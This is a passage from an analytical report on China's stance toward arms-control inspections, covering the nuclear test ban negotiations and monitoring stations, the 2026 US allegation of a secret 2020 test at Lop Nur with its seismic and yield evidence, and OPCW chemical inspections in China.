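Japan responded to the tests by cutting aid to China. It suspended part of its grant aid after the test of May 1995, and in August it froze government grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts believed that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. After the test of July 1996, Japan also considered stopping its cheap loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but took no action. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating loans worth about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said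 it would restore the grants.

There were also protests closer to Lop Nur. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained formally about environmental damage, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in the region. President Jiang Zemin said that he understood the concern but that there was no evidence of harm.

Developing countries probably had a different kind of influence, because China presented itself as one of them and had called for nuclear disarmament for decades. In its statement on the moratorium, China described the decision as partly a response to countries without nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

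*China and the CTBT Negotiations* gives more weight to China's own priorities. Zou writes that economic development came first, and that China needed peaceful surroundings to achieve it. China also had an effective nuclear force by then and planned to keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing. This account is compatible with the one about outside pressure. The pressure did not stop China's final tests, but it made it harder to continue testing afterward, when further tests were probably worth less.

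Very little of this pressure was about inspections. Japan and the Central Asian states wanted the explosions to stop, and they had no obvious reason to care whether an inspection needed 26 votes or 30. China's isolation made a treaty hard to refuse but left Sha free to bargain over what the treaty would allow inside China. Washington wanted to keep China from leaving, which gave him leverage.

### What a signature obliges, and why no inspector can come

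China signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Under the law of treaties, a country that has signed but not ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A nuclear test would almost certainly defeat that purpose. China also has a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing, which China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrated on its thirtieth anniversary as a sign of restraint and reliability. Neither the signature nor the moratorium obliges China to admit inspectors.

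Only a treaty in force could do that, and the CTBT cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors or research facilities have ratified it. The treaty's organisation in Vienna reports that 178 countries had ratified it by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026), but nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

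China helped to create this obstacle. Together with Russia and Britain, it insisted that the treaty bind India, Israel and Pakistan as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. India warned in June 1996 that it would not sign the treaty as it stood. That month Ramaker proposed allowing the treaty to take effect after about five and a half years if 75 countries had ratified it. China, Russia, Britain and Pakistan rejected the idea out of hand.

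The condition made it much less likely that China would ever be bound by the inspection rules it had negotiated, but this does not show that China was trying to keep inspectors away. China had good reason to want limits on India, a neighbour and rival with a nuclear programme, and Johnson describes Britain and Russia as at least as stubborn. Even under Ramaker's plan, inspectors would not have come to China unless it had ratified.

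Signatories allow the CTBTO to build and run its network of monitoring sensors provisionally, but on-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, so the organisation can only rehearse them. In 2008 about 40 inspectors took some 50 tonnes of equipment to the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to investigate an invented country called Arcania. The script included a council vote, with at least 30 of 51 members in favour. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* described plans for a larger exercise, with around 150 tonnes of equipment.

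China has contributed to this work by donating the two gas detectors, helping to train people to use such equipment, and agreeing to host an inspection workshop in Yangzhou. The United States says that China carried out a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020, when the network recorded two very small seismic events, but no government can request an inspection to find out.

### China's monitoring stations

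The treaty assigns 12 monitoring facilities to China. The CTBTO certifies a facility once it meets the technical requirements and sends reliable data to the organisation's data centre in Vienna. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* showed this position in late 2025:

| Type | Certified | Not yet certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Hailar, Lanzhou | None |
| Auxiliary seismic | None | Baijiatuan, Kunming, Sheshan and Xi'an, all installed |
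| Radionuclide | Beijing, Guangzhou, Lanzhou | None |
| Infrasound | Kunming | Beijing, under construction |
| Radionuclide laboratory | None | Beijing, planned |

China has been slow to share data and to get its monitoring facilities certified. Half of its facilities are certified, compared with 307 of 337 worldwide. The CTBTO reported that Chinese officials agreed only in 2013 to start sending data to Vienna for testing and evaluation. The first certification, at Lanzhou, came in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. Four more followed within about two years, according to Ge's *Total Ban on Nuclear Weapons Tests*, written for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. The next was the Kunming infrasound station in 2025.

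The pace has picked up a little since. In October 2025 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, went to Beijing for a ceremony to start certification of the stations at Sheshan and Xi'an, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and the CTBTO still have no facility agreement, the legal document that would set the terms for the organisation's work at the stations.

China's working stations are the most important ones. Both of its primary seismic stations are certified, as are all three of its radionuclide stations. Primary stations form the core of the seismic network, and auxiliary stations supplement it. China is therefore sending foreigners data that could help expose a Chinese test, under a treaty it has not ratified.

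This is a real form of openness, but it is less intrusive than an inspection would be. Chinese institutions run the stations. A provincial radiation monitoring centre operates the one at Guangzhou, for example, and the seismic station at Kunming belongs to the earthquake service. Officials know where each instrument is and what it can record. They can also delay a station for years without breaking any rule.

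### Is China waiting for Washington?

Chinese officials have spoken warmly of ratification for more than twenty years. In July 2003 the foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, told the head of the organisation's preparatory commission that the government had a positive attitude towards it, according to CTBTO's *Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs expresses support for Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2003). About ten years later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the government had submitted the treaty for ratification. Diplomats have said that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is still considering it. But the congress does not defy the country's leaders, so the long delay mostly shows that they have not wanted a vote.

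The usual explanation for China's failure to ratify is that it is waiting for the United States. In October 1999 President Clinton failed to get the two-thirds majority he needed in the Senate, and George W. Bush's administration then opposed the treaty for eight years. In Johnson's view, this eased the pressure on China to ratify. From the Chinese side, Sha (2014) wrote in *US can untie the nuclear knot* that he personally thought American behaviour explained the hesitation, and that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified.

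China has a strategic reason to delay ratification. Sha put the number of nuclear tests at 1,032 for the United States and 45 for China. A test ban freezes that difference in experience, but the difference could grow if China bound itself while the United States remained free to test. Russia evidently reasons similarly, since it withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 cannot fully explain China's failure to ratify. Britain and France ratified in 1998 without waiting for the United States, and Russia ratified in 2000, after the Senate vote. China could have ratified in the three years between its signature and the vote, when the American president supported the treaty. It may have been waiting for the Senate to decide, but in that case the rejection prolonged an existing delay.

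China may also have held off ratifying because of India, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and has never signed the treaty. Johnson had the impression that China was waiting for the United States "and perhaps even India", which would fit the position China took in Geneva. Sha's article does not rule this out. He was a former negotiator giving a personal opinion in a state newspaper to put pressure on Washington, and his assurance does not commit the Chinese government.

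Fear of inspection is probably not the main reason for China's delay. If China ratified tomorrow, the treaty still could not enter into force without eight other countries, including the United States, and inspections could not begin until it did. Ratifying would therefore reveal few of China's secrets, and it would embarrass the United States. China's failure to ratify anyway suggests that its leaders care more about keeping the same freedom to test as their rivals than about avoiding inspection. Inspections might matter more to them if the other countries were close to ratifying and inspectors could realistically visit China's test site at Lop Nur.

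China is very unlikely to ratify the treaty before the United States does, but nobody knows whether it would ratify soon afterwards, because the United States has never ratified. Even if both did, India, Pakistan or North Korea could each keep the treaty's inspectors out of China by staying outside it.

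## The American charge that China tested in secret at Lop Nur

Until the test ban takes effect, a government that suspects another of a nuclear test has to make its case without inspecting the site. The United States has been building a case against China since 2019, and in February 2026 it alleged that China had conducted a test on 22 June 2020. China denies the charge. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it by mid-February.

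### Zero yield and subcritical experiments

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but does not define them. Its negotiators understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Under this zero-yield standard, even a nuclear explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT is a violation.

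In a subcritical experiment, which is lawful, scientists use conventional explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium, and the chain reaction dies out. The United States conducts these experiments in tunnels in Nevada, and experts believe China and Russia have similar programmes, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

China may not accept the strict American reading of the treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that China and Russia may think it permits small chain reactions as long as the explosion is not too big. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state who has presented much of the case against China, said in October 2026 that all five recognised nuclear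 powers had agreed on the strict reading during the negotiations. China denies that it tested at all and has not defended a small test as lawful.

A slightly supercritical experiment needs much the same tunnels, explosives and plutonium as a subcritical one. Satellite pictures of digging at a test site therefore cannot show which kind a country is preparing.

### The charges from 2019 to 2026

In August 2019 the State Department wrote in its annual compliance report that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The report did not conclude that China had broken its commitments, Liang notes, and its wording was loose enough to cover lawful experiments.

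The State Department's 2020 report described a high level of activity at Lop Nur, extensive digging and the use of explosive containment chambers, which are strong vessels that hold in the blast and debris of an experiment. The department also accused China of frequently blocking data from its monitoring stations. It wrote that all this raised concerns about whether China was keeping to zero yield.

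Containment chambers are weak evidence of a nuclear test, because a laboratory would also want them for subcritical experiments. The charge about the stations had some basis. A CTBTO spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that data from China's five certified stations had stopped in 2018, but there had been no interruptions since the end of August 2019. China broke no binding rule by stopping the data. The gap covered part of the period that worried Washington, but it seems to have ended about ten months before the alleged test.

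Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the first direct accusation at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. According to the official text, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". DiNanno added that the Chinese military had used decoupling, setting off an explosion in a large cavity to muffle its seismic waves.

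DiNanno did not give a yield for the 2020 test. The figure of hundreds of tons referred to tests in preparation, but some accounts applied it to the 2020 test, including the China Daily article *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026).

Yeaw gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, about 720 km away, and Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The station belongs to the CTBTO's network. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw would not estimate the yield or say whether the United States had other intelligence. By September, American officials were describing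 a 10-ton nuclear explosion, and the two governments were discussing the matter in confidential talks, according to the Arms Control Association.

### What the instruments recorded

People have quoted two CTBTO statements against each other. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes. He said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that later analysis had not changed that (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). On 17 February, after Yeaw had given a time and a magnitude, the CTBTO said that its network had detected two very small events on 22 June 2020, 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below 500 tonnes, the size above which the network can identify a test, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause from its own data.

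The two statements are compatible, because an event can be too weak to identify and still appear in the recordings. However, two events fit poorly with Yeaw's account of a single explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates for them are about 59 km apart. With signals this weak, the calculated locations could be some way off, but Washington has not publicly explained the second event.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found the signal independently. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake makes rock slide along a fault and usually produces strong shear waves. In this signal the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station, because the relative strength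 of the two waves varies with direction. It could not confirm or refute the American charge, or locate the source precisely.

Seismologists can better tell an earthquake from an explosion when the event is larger. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) used recordings from across central Asia to study a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site. They found that its waves were more like those of earlier local earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. Waves from the 2020 event were roughly a hundred times weaker. China's declared tests of the 1990s were larger than both events, with magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 according to RCTWG (2026), a tsunami group in northern California.

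Small seismic events are also common in this part of China. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method that looks for weak signals resembling those of 76 known events. The search covered an area somewhat larger than France. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one event there for those days, while Kitov's method produced 30. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, so Kitov suspected that most came from mining and other industry.

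The alleged test falls within those hours too, although a test crew might also work during the day. Kitov did not know the alleged time and so did not check whether any of the 30 events matched it, and no analyst had reviewed the events. Still, the study suggests that a small blast in the region would be unremarkable unless its location were suspicious, and seismologists cannot precisely locate the alleged test.

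Satellite images add little evidence either way. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, including at Tunnel 5, where analysts have noted much activity since 2020. But they compared only two images, taken three months apart, of one part of a large site, and an underground test may leave no visible change on the surface.

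The pair also searched earthquake databases. The only nearby event they reported that day was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 km away, 80 minutes after the alleged test. It is almost certainly the one event in the CTBTO's bulletin, and both the pair and Kitov ruled it out as a test.

The public evidence supports the claim that a small event occurred near Lop Nur at 09:18 and suggests, less firmly, that it was an explosion. It does not show that any explosion was nuclear. The United States may have better evidence that it has not released, such as intercepted communications or a human source, but outsiders cannot assess it.

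### How large was it?

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude with a relation of this form:

*m = a + b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock. Common values for hard rock in a geologically stable region are *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75. For magnitude 2.75, log₁₀ *Y* is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27, so *Y* is about 0.0054, or roughly 5 tonnes. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* gives the same figure.

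The calculation assumes that rock surrounded the explosive tightly. In a large cavity, the shock weakens before it reaches the walls and passes less of its energy into the rock, an effect called decoupling. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, the strongest decoupling on record made an explosion in salt look 70 times smaller than it was. The Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock. Kitov puts the factor for long, tunnel-like cavities at 5 to 10.

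| Setting of the explosion | Factor by which it looks smaller | Yield that would produce magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | 1 | About 5 tonnes |
| Long cavity, like a tunnel | 5 to 10 | About 30 to 50 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | About 110 to 220 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | About 380 tonnes |

The last row is probably too high for Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez write that the site lies in a salt lake and so suits decoupling, but salt on the surface does not prove that there is a thick layer below. According to Liang, China's earlier underground tests there were in granite and other rock.

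The other rows are also uncertain, because seismologists derived the relation from much larger explosions and small changes in its constants can change the estimated yield substantially. If *a* were 0.4 lower, as it might be in a more geologically active region, the estimate of 5 tonnes would rise to about 18. Ben Dando, head of seismology at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tonnes without decoupling, and to hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne with it.

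The American figure of 10 tons is hard to reconcile with strong decoupling. If a cavity had muffled a 10-ton explosion by a factor of 20, the explosion would have looked like half a ton and registered a seismic magnitude of about 2.0. Either the muffling was slight, or the 10 tons refers to the explosion's apparent size rather than its actual size. American officials have not publicly said which.

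The size of any test affects what China could have learned from it. The National Academies study found that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne could help to improve warhead designs. A safety test checks that a warhead won't produce a nuclear explosion if one of its conventional charges goes off by accident. Rodgers and Bermudez mention an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons, and they list a similar accident as one possible explanation for the 2020 event.

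None of these calculations can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Seismic waves come from pressure on rock, and 5 tonnes of mining explosive produces much the same waves as a 5-tonne nuclear blast. American scientists used this similarity on 30 September 2026, when they set off conventional explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026).

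### What inspectors could have found, and when

Inspectors on the ground could look for signs that only a nuclear explosion leaves. The most useful are radioactive gases, but these disappear first.

| Evidence | What it could establish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny aftershocks as the rock settles | Where to search | Days to weeks |
| Radioactive xenon | That atoms were splitting | Half-lives from about 9 hours to 12 days |
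| Argon-37, which forms when neutrons hit calcium in rock | That there was a burst of neutrons underground | Half-life of 35 days |
| Fission products in the debris | That the explosion was nuclear, and roughly when it happened | Years to decades |
| A cavity or damaged tunnel | That there was an explosion of some kind | Decades |

Finding the gas from a test this small would be hard. A 10-tonne nuclear explosion splits only about half a gram of plutonium, and a well-sealed chamber could hold most of the gas. Kitov points out, though, that vaporised material tends to escape through cracks in hard rock, so leaks might reveal even a test that seismometers missed.

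Any radioactive xenon and argon from the June 2020 explosion would have decayed by December 2026. Longer-lived fission products would still be there if the explosion was nuclear, but inspectors would have to drill into the right spot or enter the right tunnel to find them. They would also have to distinguish new debris from that of China's earlier tests, which they could do by comparing products that decay at different speeds.

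A single inspection also could not have covered both of the locations the CTBTO calculated. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 km in any direction, and the two points are 59 km apart. The requesting government would have had to choose one, or place the area between them on the chance that the calculated locations were wrong.

Any request for an inspection would also have had to come quickly. The United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, and officials haven't disclosed when analysts first connected the signal with a test. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret it. If so, inspectors might not have reached Lop Nur in time even if the treaty had been in force, because nobody would have asked for them while the gas was still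 there.

### Pretext or concealment

China has replied mainly by attacking American motives. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge when DiNanno made it in Geneva, according to ThePrint. Within days the foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. On 11 February Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, cited the CTBTO's first statement as a rebuttal, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The CTBTO disclosed the two small events six days later.

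Considerable evidence supports the Chinese suspicion. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno presented the charge as an explanation of that order. Weitz reports that in March 2026 DiNanno told a Senate committee that holding back while China and Russia tested in secret "creates intolerable disadvantage to the United States". American interest in testing also predates the charge. Weitz cites media reports that some officials late in Trump's first term considered a test to press China and Russia into arms control.

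But the State Department had published its concerns in 2019, long before Trump's order, and foreign seismologists confirmed a signal. If the United States set off a new round of testing, it would also lose some of its lead in experience, because each test would probably teach Chinese scientists more than American ones. American officials may well both believe the charge and find it useful.

Ratification by China alone would not let any inspector in, though Beijing is also accused of hiding behind a treaty it has not ratified. In October 2026 the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association. Yeaw is right that the network cannot enforce zero yield, and a very small test in a sealed chamber might escape inspectors too. But the United States, which complains about weak verification, has not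 ratified the treaty that would allow inspections either.

China is more open to criticism for not taking steps that it could take without the treaty. It has its own seismic stations, and releasing recordings from any near Lop Nur might help to locate the event and show whether it was an earthquake. It could also invite a foreign team to the site, as Weitz proposes, though he thinks this unlikely after China obstructed inquiries into the origin of COVID-19. The United States has not publicly offered China an inspection of the American test site either, but the Chinese site is the one under suspicion.

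Foreigners who study such data can also face arrest in China. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who works on detecting nuclear tests, had been detained there for nearly two years and faced trial on spying charges, Landay reported for Reuters in July 2026. A 2020 technical report by Chen used data from stations in China, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. No public evidence connects the arrest with Lop Nur, but it may discourage other seismologists from working with Chinese data.

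### Talk of visits

In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five powers discuss ways to build confidence about testing, including better detection of tests of any size. In October CNN reported that Washington and Beijing had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNN's sources said China had raised the idea first and the talks had covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The Americans had also discussed visits to test sites. Three days after the report, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had not proposed reciprocal visits.

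The denial concerned who proposed the visits, so it does not settle whether the two sides discussed them. The Chinese news site Guancha had carried the CNN story without disputing it. It described the contacts as informal and such visits as a way to build trust, not as arms reduction talks. It also mentioned that in March 2026 China had taken diplomats from nearly 20 countries to 816, a nuclear facility in Chongqing that is no longer in use.

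In an older and more striking precedent, the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur, according to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. The visits followed exchanges between scientists that began in the late 1970s. China has therefore been willing to show Americans its test site, but they came as invited guests. Under the test-ban treaty, other governments would decide whether inspectors came and where they searched. Visitors to a laboratory would learn little about what happened in 2020, and China would presumably choose which tunnels to show invited guests at Lop Nur.

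## Routine inspection that China accepts at chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites

China has much less control over inspections of its chemical plants than it would have over another American visit to Lop Nur, its nuclear test site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which declared plants to inspect, and China must admit the inspectors. China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to its State Council Information Office. The total had passed 726 by July 2025, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025). No other country has received as many. These inspections are evidence against the claim that China rejects foreign inspectors on principle.

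### How inspectors check a chemical plant

An inspection starts with the declarations governments file each year. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals that matter most for weapons into three schedules. It also covers thousands of plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 facilities worldwide that were open to inspection.

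| What the facility handles | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin and mustard gas | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2: includes ingredients of nerve agents | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3: chemicals such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemicals above a set quantity | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

The OPCW then selects the sites, choosing Schedule 2 plants by risk and Schedule 3 and other plants by a weighted lottery. The host government gets at least 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for the others. The government can't refuse the visit, but it can reject individual inspectors on the OPCW's list in advance.

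Plant staff brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and up to 24 hours at the others. They compare equipment, stocks and records with the declaration, and look for signs that the plant has made Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 3 and other plants, the inspectors need the host's agreement to see records or go beyond the declared units.

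Inspectors may ask for samples, which plant staff usually take while the inspectors watch. The inspectors prefer to analyse the samples on site with their own equipment. Sampling is rare, and took place in only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. The team gives its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection and sends the government a draft report within ten days. The final report goes to the OPCW's director-general with the government's comments attached.

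Most of the problems that inspectors find concern paperwork. In 2024 they recommended adding information to the declaration after 108 of the 200 inspections, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Three plants turned out not to qualify for inspection, because of errors in their declarations. None of the 200 inspections left what the OPCW calls an uncertainty about compliance.

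### China's share of the inspections

China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection. That was about 28% of the world total, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023). But from 2018 to 2022, China hosted only 75 of the OPCW's 804 industry inspections, or about 9%.

The pandemic explains some of this gap. In 2022, under a temporary arrangement with the OPCW, China received 14 inspections at Schedule 2 plants and one at a Schedule 1 facility, but none at the far more numerous other plants. A rule in the convention explains more of it. A country's Schedule 3 and other plants can together receive at most 20 visits a year, or three plus 5% of its declared sites of those kinds if that is lower. The limit of 20 applies once a country has 340 such sites, so it mainly protects countries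 with very large chemical industries. In 2024 it would have held China to at most 14% of the visits of this type.

A Chinese plant manager can therefore expect to see an inspector rarely, if ever. Even at 30 visits a year, inspectors would need 46 years to reach all 1,390 sites once. The total of 508 inspections is less impressive for a country with that many sites and nearly three decades of membership. The system can still deter cheating, because a manager can't know when a visit will come.

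China has built a large administration to handle inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A committee of 17 government departments coordinates them, and a permanent office in the industry ministry does the daily work. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, some cities and counties with large chemical industries have their own offices. In 2019 China published a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals, which it had checked with the OPCW, to help companies work out what to declare.

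### What China wants to change

China (2023) set out its complaints about industry inspection in a position paper for that year's review of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its main demand was that any reform add no burden on industry, and most of its proposals would reduce the number of visits to Chinese sites or limit the inspectors' discretion. It did not object to foreigners entering plants.

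China has proposed that the OPCW reassess the risk of plants handling a group of Schedule 2 phosphorus compounds, known as 2B04, and re-inspect them less often. These plants now make up 60 to 70% of declared Schedule 2 facilities. Some of the compounds are flame retardants for textiles and building materials, and demand for them has grown as buyers turn away from older types. The proposal has a commercial case, but the same group includes ingredients of nerve agents. Inspectors found a 2B04 chemical at a Syrian military research centre in 2018, and the OPCW was still seeking an explanation six years later.

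China also wants to change the lottery that selects ordinary chemical plants for inspection. The lottery favours plants that inspectors have never visited, and smaller countries are running out of them. The OPCW expected the number of countries with unvisited plants to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate inspections on countries like China. China proposed that a plant should count as uninspected again once enough time had passed since its first visit, so that many foreign plants would return to the lottery.

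Other proposals would simplify procedures and reduce what China calls "arbitrary discretion" in judging the results of inspections. China also insisted that the OPCW's staff get approval from member states before introducing temporary measures. Any country with a large chemical industry might make similar requests. These requests suggest that China sees the inspections as a burden, since a government that feared exposure would probably be less interested in better databases and clearer forms.

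### Old weapons, Chinese and Japanese

Chemical inspections in China have also reached military sites. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports that when China ratified the convention, it declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and said it had dismantled it. China is one of 14 countries that declared former production plants. By the end of 2023, the OPCW had certified that 74 of the 97 plants declared by these countries had been destroyed and the other 23 converted to peaceful use. Inspectors who visited such plants in China were therefore checking a capability that China said it had already given up.

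China also opens a military facility to the OPCW. The convention allows each member one small facility to make Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing protective equipment. China's belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence of the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences, and the OPCW made a technical visit there in June 2019.

Many of China's other inspections concern the large numbers of chemical shells and canisters that Japanese troops buried or abandoned in China around the end of the Second World War. People have since found them at more than 120 places. The convention obliges Japan to destroy them, with Chinese cooperation, and the OPCW checks the work. These checks accounted for 146 of the 621 inspections that China had received by April 2023.

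China welcomes visits to the sites where Japan is destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, and wants more of them. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper calls on the OPCW to strengthen its supervision and verification of the destruction. In September 2026 the OPCW's director-general and diplomats from 12 countries finished a tour of excavation and destruction sites in Jilin province, Xinhua reported. By the end of 2024 Japan had destroyed 118,620 of about 153,700 declared items, but it had missed four deadlines. Chinese diplomats warned at an event in The Hague that it might miss a fifth in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

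About a quarter of the inspections in China's total put pressure on Japan, because each visit supports China's case against it. These inspections show that China can let foreign inspectors work on its territory for years, at sites with live munitions, but China reveals none of its own secrets there.

### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Under the same convention, any member can request a challenge inspection in China, even at an undeclared military base. In 1984 the United States proposed such inspections with no right of refusal. China was among the countries that wanted stronger protection against abuse. The United States later retreated from its proposal after considering what foreigners might see at American military sites, and the negotiators settled on managed access.

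When China joined the convention, it stated that members must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. The statement does not change China's obligations, because the convention allows no reservations to its articles.

The voting rule for chemical challenge inspections is much less favourable to China than the one it later won for nuclear test inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so China would need 31 votes to block one, including its own if it had a seat. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 of the 51 council members can block an inspection by not voting for it.

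China accepted the inspection rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but by 1995 it was opposing a similar rule in the nuclear test ban talks. Between those dates, a search of the Chinese ship *Yin He* found none of the chemical weapons ingredients it was suspected of carrying. China also had more to protect at its Lop Nur nuclear test site than in a chemical weapons programme it said it had closed. Either could explain the change, and Chinese negotiators may have had both in mind.

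No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, in China or anywhere else, so China's legal commitment to accept them is untested, though it has long accepted routine visits. The United States might not be more willing to accept a challenge inspection, since its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

China has been less cooperative when inspectors are asked to assign blame. It told the Executive Council that it pays more than 20% of the OPCW's budget, the second-largest contribution (China, 2025). But it voted against the budget five years in a row from 2018 because it included funding for a team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria. China argued that the team had no basis in the convention. American support is no longer assured either, since the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying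 chemical weapons, according to Koblentz (2026) in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

### American doubts about China's compliance

The United States used to accuse China of failing to declare all of its past and present chemical weapons programme. According to NTI, the State Department's March 2012 compliance report omitted that charge. The United States raised a different concern in 2021 and has said since then that it cannot certify China's compliance.

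The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) raises two concerns about China's compliance. Scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of drugs such as fentanyl, which can incapacitate or kill when inhaled, and other organisations were carrying out military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The report certifies that Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria are violating the convention, but makes no such finding about China.

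American officials raised the matter with China at two meetings in November 2023. China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. It had opposed a 2021 decision by the convention's members against the aerosol use of such drugs in law enforcement. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention lets each country choose its own policing methods, as long as the types and quantities of chemicals suit that purpose.

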